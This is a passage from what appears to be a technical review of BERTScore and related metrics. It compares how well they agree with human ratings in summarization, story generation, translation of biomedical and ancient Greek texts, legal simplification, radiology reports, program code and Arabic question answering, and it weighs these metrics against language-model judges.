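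Still, in direct comparisons on the SummEval ratings and the 2008 contest data, the only metrics significantly better than some others at ranking systems were BERTScore and QAEval, which generates questions from the reference and tries to answer them from the candidate. BERTScore was significantly better than all the others at scoring single summaries. But on Bhandari and colleagues' data, the ROUGE metrics again did well and BERTScore had no such lead.

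The two datasets draw on the same news articles, so the difference must come partly from the human scores and partly from the choice of summaries. Fabbri and colleagues picked their articles at random, while Bhandari and colleagues picked theirs to cover a range of metric scores, from hard articles to easy ones. Deutsch, Dror and Roth suspect that this range makes the summaries easier to tell apart, and they consider the SummEval sample more representative. Their argument about sampling favours BERTScore, but it doesn't settle whether expert ratings or counts of facts are the better measure of a summary.

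### Telling similar systems apart

A metric can get a high correlation by separating very good systems from very bad ones, but researchers seldom need to make that distinction. Deutsch, Dror and Roth surveyed papers on CNN/DailyMail in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) and found that new systems improved on earlier ones by an average of only 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They therefore recalculated the correlations using only pairs of systems with similar scores.

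Over all pairs of systems in SummEval, BERTScore's Kendall correlation with the relevance ratings was 0.77, which means it put about 88% of the pairs in the same order as the experts. For the 20% of pairs with the closest BERTScores, the correlation fell to 0.42, or about 71% of pairs in the same order. Published papers typically report ROUGE-1 improvements of half a point or less. For pairs of systems that close, ROUGE-1's correlation was 0.08 on SummEval and 0 on Bhandari and colleagues' data, which is little better than chance.

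BERTScore seems to rank close pairs of systems more accurately than ROUGE, but the evidence is limited. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs, so the closest fifth contains only 24. BERTScore ranked about 17 of these correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about one half to 85%. Deutsch and colleagues also point out that human ratings are least reliable for systems of nearly equal quality, so some of the apparent mistakes may be the raters' errors.

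Fabbri and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.43 between BERTScore F1 and relevance, compared with 0.77 in the other study, although both used the same expert ratings. The number of references, the encoder and the number of articles scored could all contribute to the gap. A difference this large is a good reason not to rely on any single published correlation.

Bhandari and colleagues saw the same decline as they removed the weaker systems from their full set of 25. Agreement with people fell for every metric, and some correlations became negative. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) recommends continually collecting new human ratings for the latest systems, which are likely to be close in quality, and testing whether metrics can distinguish between them. The systems in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019, and current language models write much better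 summaries than most of them.

### When the reference is worse than the candidate

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compares four ways of collecting human ratings on CNN/DailyMail. BERTScore F1 had a system-level Kendall correlation of 0.78 with ratings based on the reference, but -0.18 with ratings from one of the other methods. BERTScore recall was more stable, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.73 across the four methods.

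When human raters judge a summary by comparing it with a reference, some correlation with BERTScore is expected, because both scores depend on similarity to the same text. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that BERTScore measures similarity to the reference, but weaker evidence that it measures quality, unless the reference is a good summary.

On CNN/DailyMail, it often isn't. The dataset's references are bullet points from news websites, joined together into a paragraph. Fabbri and colleagues' experts rated them too:

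| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| First three sentences of the article | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BART, a 2019 model | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

The reference summaries score lower than the first three sentences of the article on all four qualities. One reference ends by inviting the reader to click for the latest Manchester United news. A candidate summary that rightly omits this invitation has lower recall than one that includes it.

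Better models make this problem worse. In their review, Oliva and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which people preferred summaries by GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, while reference-based metrics ranked them lower. In another study they describe, replacing the references with summaries by freelance writers improved ROUGE-L's agreement with human ratings of faithfulness. The same change should help BERTScore, which also depends on the reference, but paying writers gives up much of the savings that make automatic metrics attractive.

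BERTScore is a reasonable way to separate strong summarization systems from weak ones, and perhaps a better one than ROUGE. It helps to check recall as well as F1, because F1 may not drop even when a summary stops halfway. Neither score measures whether a summary is true to its source.

### Why one reference can't cover an open question

Suppose someone asks for a city on the Danube, and the reference answer is "Vienna". "Budapest" is also right, but "Berlin" is wrong. All three are Central European capitals and appear in similar contexts, so the vectors for "Budapest" and "Berlin" may be about equally close to the one for "Vienna". BERTScore doesn't take the question as input, and the reference alone doesn't show that the river matters.

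In conversation, the range of good replies is even wider, and most of them don't paraphrase the reference. If a friend asks "How was your weekend?" and the reference is "Great, we went hiking", then "Quiet, I mostly slept" is a good reply that has almost nothing in common with it. "Great, we went hiking tomorrow" would score higher, even though it makes no sense.

Adding references helps if there are only a few right answers. If ten references each name a different city on the Danube, "Budapest" would probably match one exactly and "Berlin" would not. Extra references help much less with advice, opinions or stories, where nobody can list the good answers in advance. *RECOM* has many human replies per question, but raw scores still barely separated real answers from mismatched ones.

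### Language-model judges

Many researchers now use a large language model to judge open-ended text. They give the model the task, the output, a set of criteria and, optionally, a reference or source document, then ask it to score the output or choose the better of two. A model trained on enough geography can accept "Budapest" and reject "Berlin" whatever the reference is, and it can rate coherence and factual accuracy separately, which BERTScore can't do.

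Judges have biases of their own. Oliva and colleagues list several from earlier research:

- They tend to prefer longer answers.
- They can give high scores to well-written answers that contain factual errors.
- They tend to favour text of a kind that is familiar to the model.
- Different wordings of the instructions can produce different scores, even for the same quality.
- They can have social biases from their training data, as BERTScore's encoders do.

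In one study from the review, asking the judge to explain its rating significantly improved its agreement with people. The judge's preference for familiar text is harder to remove, and it matters most when the judge and the system being tested are the same model or closely related.

### A story benchmark that compares the two

*What Comes Next?* offers a recent comparison of BERTScore with language-model judges. Its story benchmark, Omni-StoryBench, contains 900 pairs of consecutive pages from children's books. A system receives the first page and a description of what should happen next, and has to produce narration, a picture and a line of speech for the next page. The real next page serves as the reference. Three language models also rate the narration, and the benchmark averages their scores.

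Across 32 configurations, BERTScore's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.704 with the judges' ranking. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. Because the judges are also models, this correlation doesn't measure agreement with human readers. If BERTScore and the judges share a bias that readers don't have, it raises the correlation without being detected.

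There are three more reasons to be careful with the 0.704. First, one of the judges' four criteria is whether the story matches the real next page in meaning, so their ratings aren't independent of the reference. Second, the 32 configurations use only 13 main models, combined with various image and speech generators. Changing the image generator shouldn't affect the narration much, so there are far fewer than 32 independent results. Third, the instructions specify the characters, actions and setting of the next page, so the reference is a much better guide than it would be for an open-ended story.

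The two methods differ most visibly in how they score long texts. The real narrations average 107 characters, while those by the largest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, average over 200. The judges gave these long texts high scores, but their BERTScores were only slightly higher than those of the weaker systems. The researchers think the BERTScore results have some merit, because a children's book needs short, simple sentences and the extra detail doesn't suit the style.

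Only ratings by readers could show how much of this is bias in the judges. Their criteria reward a text for meeting all the conditions in the instructions, and a longer text can mention more of them. BERTScore tends to be higher for shorter texts, as in *RECOM*, because extra details have no match in a short reference and lower the precision score. A reader who wanted a richer story might agree with the judges.

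### Cost, repeatability and agreement

BERTScore takes much less computation than a large judge, which is a much larger model and often has to process a long set of instructions with every output. Using three judges, as Omni-StoryBench does, triples the work. The difference matters little for a few hundred answers, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to score every version of a system during training.

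BERTScore is also easier to repeat. With the same texts, encoder and software versions, it should return the same score apart from tiny rounding differences, and other researchers can see from its settings code what to install. A judge may give a different score on a second run if its output involves random sampling. If it runs on a company's servers, the company can update or withdraw the model. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using a judge with downloadable weights, fixing its version and turning sampling off, but they still have to publish the full instructions.

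Oliva and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that language-model judges often match human ratings better than older metrics do. But one survey they cite found that the correlations were only low to moderate and varied a lot between methods. A 2025 study of 20 datasets, which they also review, found that language models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and that no model was best at everything. Most of this evidence comes from models now well behind the best, so current judges may do better.

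Judge models don't always have the advantage, even in recent tests. In the 2025 translation task, they were best at ranking systems, but BERTScore was in the top groups for scoring single passages. A smaller trained metric can also agree with people better than a large judge does. Gomes and colleagues compared BEiTScore with EXPERT, a judge with about 13 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned to score captions, on six sets of captions with human ratings. The larger version of BEiTScore has 675 million parameters and needs about one thirtieth of the computation, but it agreed better with the human ratings on five of the six sets.

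Three of those five wins were on datasets whose training portions Gomes and colleagues had used to train BEiTScore. On the other three datasets, it won two and lost one:

| Dataset | BEiTScore (larger version) | EXPERT |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K, expert ratings | 0.602 | 0.567 |
| Flickr8K, crowd ratings | 0.396 | 0.393 |
| Composite | 0.595 | 0.618 |

These Kendall correlations are close enough to suggest that a small encoder can compete with a large judge when there are human ratings to train it on. Suitable ratings are harder to collect for open-ended questions and stories because people disagree about what makes a good answer or story.

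## Does it carry over to specialist fields and other languages?

COMET and BLEURT were trained mostly on ratings of WMT translations, so they may be poor at scoring a translated contract or hospital report. BERTScore isn't trained on ratings, so it should lose less accuracy when the kind of text changes.

A trained metric may lose some accuracy in a new field and still be more accurate than BERTScore there, if it was much more accurate to begin with.

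### Biomedical translations

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, tested this on abstracts of biomedical papers. They took the output of 21 translation systems in 11 language directions and commissioned new reference translations. Linguists with medical experience then marked the errors, which produced about 25,000 judgments of single segments.

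Correlations from two test sets aren't directly comparable, because one set may simply be harder. Zouhar and colleagues therefore looked at each metric's lead over the average of three surface metrics: BLEU, chrF and TER, which counts edits. The first two columns of figures are their Kendall correlations, and the last two are the leads that follow from them:

| Metric | WMT texts | Biomedical texts | Lead, WMT | Lead, biomedical |
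|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (2021 version) | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| GEMBA-DA, a language-model judge | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | -0.009 |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | -0.068 |
| BLEU | 0.134 | 0.213 | | |

BLEURT does about as well as BERTScore on WMT texts and far worse on biomedical ones, as expected from the argument. In the biomedical test, COMET loses about a third of its lead but is still the best metric. A version of COMET trained further on WMT error annotations loses more than half of its lead, which falls from 0.186 to 0.081.

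BERTScore's lead over BLEU alone falls from 0.082 on the WMT texts to 0.014 on the biomedical ones, because BLEU does much better there. TER does worse on the biomedical texts, so the size of BERTScore's lead depends a good deal on the choice of baseline. The two test sets also cover different languages, and 72% of the biomedical segments had no errors, compared with 45% of the WMT ones. Zouhar and colleagues caution that they tested only one new field.

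A fairly small number of extra ratings can reduce COMET's weakness. In a separate experiment on three language directions, adding 1,000 biomedical judgments to its training data raised its correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

### Galen's Greek

BERTScore's best result against trained metrics comes from a much smaller study. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translate 20 passages by the Greek physician Galen into English, giving 60 translations. Half the passages came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two published English translations. The other half came from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English, so a member of the team wrote the reference translations.

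At least two experts checked every translation against the Greek and agreed on its errors. The score started at 100 and lost 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, per 100 words. These are the Pearson correlations with that score:

| Metric | All 60 | *On Mixtures* (30) | Drug recipes (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.75 | -0.10 | 0.85 |
| COMET | 0.60 | -0.07 | 0.62 |
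| BLEU | 0.45 | -0.08 | 0.42 |
| BLEURT | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The 0.75 correlation depends entirely on the recipe book. Translations of *On Mixtures* were nearly all good, with an average score of 95.2, and no metric separated the better ones from the worse. Quality varied far more in the recipe book, mainly because all three models badly translated two passages full of rare minerals and plants. ChatGPT scored 0 on one of them. A few very low scores like these can produce a high Pearson correlation on their own.

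Rank correlations are less sensitive to such extremes. Over all 60 translations, BERTScore's was 0.43, below COMET's 0.51. Within the recipe book, BERTScore's was higher, at 0.71 to COMET's 0.65, so its agreement with human judgment there was not due only to the two very bad translations.

Zainaldin and colleagues warn that the ranking of the metrics is only suggestive at this sample size, and that nobody should rely on any of them alone. The 95% confidence intervals for BERTScore (0.62 to 0.85) and COMET (0.41 to 0.74) overlap, and both are probably too narrow because three translations of the same passage aren't independent.

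In both the biomedical and Greek studies, BLEURT did badly on unfamiliar text and COMET did fairly well, so a metric trained on human ratings can still work on new kinds of text. BERTScore seems a safer choice than BLEURT in a new field, but neither study shows that it is safer than COMET.

### The encoder has a home field too

BERTScore may work less well in specialist fields because its encoder learned its vectors from particular texts. RoBERTa was trained on a great deal of ordinary web English and much less pharmacology, so a technical term may have appeared too rarely for the model to give it a useful vector. Zhang and colleagues also chose which RoBERTa layer to use based on translations that were mostly news.

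Rare terms have a further problem, because the tokenizer splits them into pieces that may mean little on their own. Hyperkalemia is too much potassium in the blood, and hypokalemia is too little. Suppose a tokenizer splits them into "hyper", "kal", "emia" and "hypo", "kal", "emia". Two of the three pieces are then identical. With invented cosines, this is how well the pieces of "hyperkalemia" in a reference might match two candidates:

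| Reference piece | "hypokalemia" (wrong) | "high potassium" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| hyper | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| kal | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| emia | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | 0.92 | 0.58 |

The dangerous mistake scores far above the correct plain-English version. Idf weighting may not help, because it counts word pieces rather than whole terms. If "emia" occurs in many of the references, it gets a low weight even when the full term is rare.

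An experiment by Zouhar and colleagues supports this objection. They further trained XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual encoder behind both BERTScore and COMET in their tests, on biomedical text without any ratings. BERTScore's agreement with the linguists on biomedical translations improved, while COMET's didn't. This suggests that the encoder's limited knowledge of the field had lowered BERTScore's agreement, and that COMET's problem came from its training on ratings.

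### Insurance contracts

Legal language is a hard test for a metric that rewards near-synonyms. In Quebec law, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so replacing "vehicle" with "automobile" can change what an insurance policy covers.

In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 simplify 297 French passages from Quebec insurance forms. Five law students then rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification preserved the legal meaning. There was no separate reference, so the metrics compared each simplification with the original passage. On the test portion of about 90 passages, BERTScore's Pearson correlation with the average rating was 0.46. This was the second highest of eight metrics, behind JUDGEBERT (0.74), which the researchers had trained on the rest of the ratings. The other six ranged from -0.05 to 0.38.

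BERTScore was higher than the human rating for 82% of the passages. Beauchemin and colleagues conclude that it is too lenient for legal use, since approving a bad simplification is worse than rejecting a good one. But much of the leniency probably comes from the scale. They multiplied BERTScore by ten to match the ratings, so a raw score of 0.9 becomes 9 out of 10 even if the text is mediocre. The correlation of 0.46 is more useful because the multiplication doesn't affect it.

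JUDGEBERT's scores were never above the human ratings, which is odd because a model fitted to those ratings should err in both directions. It also had an advantage over BERTScore in this test because it was trained on ratings from the same five people and used a French encoder, while BERTScore used an English one.

The raters agreed poorly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.10 for legal meaning. Two of the five students were much stricter than the others. Even an excellent metric might not correlate highly with ratings this inconsistent.

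As in the Galen study, the correlation depended heavily on how much quality varied. When the researchers added pairs of identical sentences, rated 10, and unrelated sentences, rated 0, BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94, although it was no better at judging real simplifications.

### Radiology reports

A radiology report usually has a "findings" section, which describes what the image shows, and an "impression", which gives the conclusion. Much of the wording is standard, and changing one word can change whether the report indicates a need for treatment. BERTScore's weakness at detecting small but serious errors therefore matters more in radiology than in news translation.

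Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, used 208 studies, mostly of chest X-rays, each with a real report section and three machine-written versions. Radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in all 624 versions. A good metric should give higher scores to versions with fewer errors. The table reverses the signs of the published Kendall correlations, so higher means better agreement:

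| Metric | All reports together | Reports on the same study |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.183 | 0.195 |
| BERTScore | 0.027 | 0.160 |
| BLEU | -0.034 | 0.153 |

GREEN is a language-model judge that lists a report's errors, and two of the researchers had also worked on it.

BERTScore is nearly useless for comparing reports on different patients, as its 0.027 is not significantly different from zero. This is likely because both numbers depend on the patient. Reports on healthy chests are short and use stock phrases, so they are easy to match. In a complicated case, a system has more chances to make mistakes and a writer has more ways to word the findings.

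Comparing reports on the same study removes these differences, and BERTScore then does nearly as well as GREEN. But its correlation of 0.160 means it orders only about 58% of the pairs as the radiologists do, ignoring ties, and BLEU does almost as well. BERTScore had the highest correlation of any metric on the impressions alone, at 0.225, only slightly above ROUGE's 0.215.

The researchers also looked at each type of error separately. For omitted findings, SRR-BERT had the highest correlation, at 0.512. This metric uses a classifier to label the conditions mentioned in each report, then compares the labels. BERTScore wasn't among the top three, the lowest of which had a correlation of 0.250. BERTScore ranked first for wrong locations, such as left instead of right, but its correlation of 0.068 wasn't significantly different from zero, so no metric could reliably detect that kind of error.

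BERTScore does less well in other studies of radiology reports. *RaTEScore* (2024) introduces a metric that extracts medical terms, matches synonyms and gives more weight to terms that matter for diagnosis. On ReXVal, a set of 200 rated report pairs, the new metric's Kendall correlation with radiologists' error counts was 0.527, higher than that of every existing metric tested, including BERTScore.

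The way ReXVal's creators chose the pairs may have hurt BERTScore's results, though. *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports* (2024) describes each candidate as a real report that one of four metrics, including BERTScore, picked as the best match for the reference. Some candidates were therefore included because their BERTScores were high, whatever errors they contain.

BERTScore's agreement with experts may also vary by hospital. *ReXamine-Global* (2024) compares metrics with expert scores for reports from hospitals in six countries. BERTScore's correlation ranged from -0.28 in Lebanon to 0.17 in Germany, so a higher BERTScore went with better reports in one place and worse ones in the other. When the researchers rewrote the references in a standard style, the correlation for Australia rose from -0.26 to 0.07. With 40 candidate reports per hospital, much of this variation could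 be chance, but a result from one hospital may not apply to another.

*CRIMSON* (2026) tests metrics on 30 cases that each require a clinical judgment about which report is better. The paper's new metric, a language-model judge that weights errors by severity, got all 30 right, while every earlier metric in the comparison got fewer than 35% right. The same team designed the metric and the cases, so the results are better evidence that the earlier metrics miss clinically important differences than that the new metric catches them all.

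### Program code

Two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. Developers usually test generated code by running it on examples with known answers, but someone has to write the tests and run untrusted code safely. A metric that needed only a reference program would avoid both tasks.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023), in *CodeBERTScore*, adapted BERTScore for this purpose with three main changes:

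- The encoder is CodeBERT, which learned from program code as well as English. They trained it further on five programming languages, with a separate model for each.
- The encoder reads the programmer's instruction together with each program, so the vectors can reflect what the code is for. The instruction's own tokens, and most punctuation, don't count in the averages.
- Besides F1, the metric offers an F3 score, which gives more weight to recall.

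In one example from the CodeBERTScore paper, the reference program returns the position of an item in a list. One candidate does the same with a different loop, and another only reports whether the item is there. BLEU scores the second candidate higher, while CodeBERTScore correctly scores the first higher.

They tested the metric against developers' ratings of Python snippets and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests. In the HumanEval columns, the Kendall correlation is with whether a program passes all its tests:

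| Metric | Developers' ratings | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 0.517 | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| METEOR | 0.366 | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| chrF | 0.470 | 0.532 | 0.319 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| BLEU | 0.374 | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |

CodeBERTScore is clearly ahead on agreement with developers' ratings. Its correlation with whether code passes tests averages 0.405 over the four languages, compared with 0.400 for METEOR, so an encoder trained on code barely improves on a word-matching metric from 2005. Zhou and colleagues chose the layer and the type of F score to suit each task, although they used cross-validation to limit the resulting advantage. *MATCH* (2025), which proposes a trained metric for code, reports similar correlations for CodeBERTScore on HumanEval, from 0.33 to 0.55 depending on the language and the correlation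 coefficient used.

A later study, *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024), reported much less favorable results. It scored about 4,200 Python programs written by ten language models for HumanEval and MBPP, another set of problems. The correlation with passing the tests was 0.162 for CodeBERTScore and 0.103 for ordinary BERTScore. It was 0.186 for edit similarity, which only counts the character changes needed to match the reference.

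A model's average CodeBERTScore could also be misleading. On HumanEval, StarChat2-15B solved 36.6% of the problems and averaged 0.500, while CodeLLaMA-13B solved only 1.8% but averaged 0.705.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because Zhou and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, while Naik calculated one correlation over all problems. Some problems have short, obvious solutions that are easy to match, and others have many good solutions. As with the radiology reports, BERTScore-type metrics do better when every candidate has the same reference.

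Naik also found that CodeBERTScore follows edit similarity closely, with a Kendall correlation of 0.72. Giving the candidates' variables generic names lowered the average score from 0.879 to 0.847, although the programs still did the same thing. CodeBERTScore may therefore be a reasonable estimate of how much a programmer would need to edit a candidate to reach the reference, but it is a poor substitute for running the code.

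### Do specialist encoders help?

There are two common ways to make an encoder for a particular field. One is to train an existing encoder further on text from the field, as Zouhar and colleagues did for biomedicine. This improves the vectors but normally keeps the old vocabulary, so technical terms still split into the same pieces. The other is to train a new encoder from scratch. SciBERT, the BERTScore package's default for scientific English, was trained on scientific papers and has a vocabulary built from them, so it keeps more technical terms whole.

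Specialist encoders have helped in some tests and not in others:

| Test | Ordinary encoder | Specialist encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Code: passing the tests | 0.103 | 0.162 |
| Radiology: all reports together | 0.027 | 0.076 |
| Radiology: impressions, same study | 0.225 | 0.206 |

The code figures are from Naik, and part of the gain may come from CodeBERTScore's other changes. The radiology figures are from Xu and colleagues, again with signs reversed. They trained their encoder on three large collections of X-ray reports. This encoder raised agreement when they compared all the reports together, but ordinary BERTScore did better when they compared reports on the same study, which is more useful for choosing between systems.

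More specialised training helps less if the encoder has already been trained on material from the field. Zhou and colleagues found that CodeBERT performed almost as well as their versions specialised for single programming languages, though the specialised versions were usually slightly better on HumanEval.

An encoder labelled "clinical" doesn't necessarily work well on every kind of medical text either. Xu and colleagues tested how well encoders could find X-ray reports with the same diagnosis as a given report. Of the top five results, 60.3% were correct with their radiology encoder, 46.6% with ordinary BERT, and 38.6% with BioClinical ModernBERT, an encoder for medical text in general. The test compares whole reports rather than tokens, so it doesn't directly measure how well an encoder would work in BERTScore.

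Users also have to choose which layer of a new encoder to use. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the best layer ranged from 7 for Java to 11 for JavaScript. In a new field, users often lack the ratings or test results they need to find the best layer.

### Other languages

Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa each cover about 100 languages with a single set of weights and a single shared vocabulary. Languages with little training text get few entries in that vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits even their everyday words into small pieces, and the encoder has seen those pieces in fewer sentences. Ordinary words in these languages therefore pose the same problem as specialist terms like "hyperkalemia". Because each word takes up more tokens, less text fits within the 510-token limit.

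An encoder trained for one language can avoid much of this if there is enough text to train it, as with the French encoder that did well in the speech recognition tests. But a multilingual encoder isn't always better than one for the wrong language. In the insurance study, BERTScore reached its correlation of 0.46 using an English encoder on French text, while a multilingual model that compares whole-sentence vectors reached 0.06. The simplifications and the originals probably shared so many words that BERTScore could match them even with an English encoder.

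The case for using BERTScore in other languages should be strongest where there are no human ratings to train a metric on. Its surprisingly good result on single passages in the 2025 WMT task offers some support, since the languages included Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal. However, other changes to the test may explain that result. BERTScore also needs references, which can be just as hard to find as ratings. The same task had no references for Maasai, an East African language.

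In *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025), three people rated the answers of 22 language models to 254 Arabic questions in 13 categories, from creative writing to translation. Averaged over the categories, BERTScore's correlation with the average human rating was 0.184, compared with 0.134 for BLEU, 0.111 for ROUGE and 0.918 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a judge.

Much of this apparent failure in Arabic has little to do with the language. Many references were only one or two words long, so a correct 25-word reply has low precision if the reference is just "Paris". The surface metrics ranked SILMA-9B, a small model that gives very short answers, first, while the judge put it in the bottom third.

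To correct for this, Al-Matham and colleagues had Gemini extract the short answer from each reply before scoring it. These are some of the results:

| Category | BERTScore | BERTScore after extraction | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.408 | 0.852 | 0.977 |
| Translation | 0.390 | 0.831 | 0.899 |
| Text classification | 0.251 | 0.830 | 0.948 |
| Creative writing | -0.629 | -0.392 | 0.824 |
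| Summarisation | 0.092 | -0.604 | 0.934 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.184 | 0.346 | 0.918 |

BERTScore agrees well with human judgment on Arabic questions and translations once extraction has removed the extra words. It fails where many different answers are good, as it can in English. Extraction makes its agreement much worse on summaries, perhaps by removing content the summary needs. The test has no English version, so it doesn't show how much accuracy BERTScore loses in Arabic.

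Extraction also removes BERTScore's main practical advantage, because it requires running a large language model on every answer. The same model could grade the answers instead, and in this test its grades were closer to the human ones in every category.
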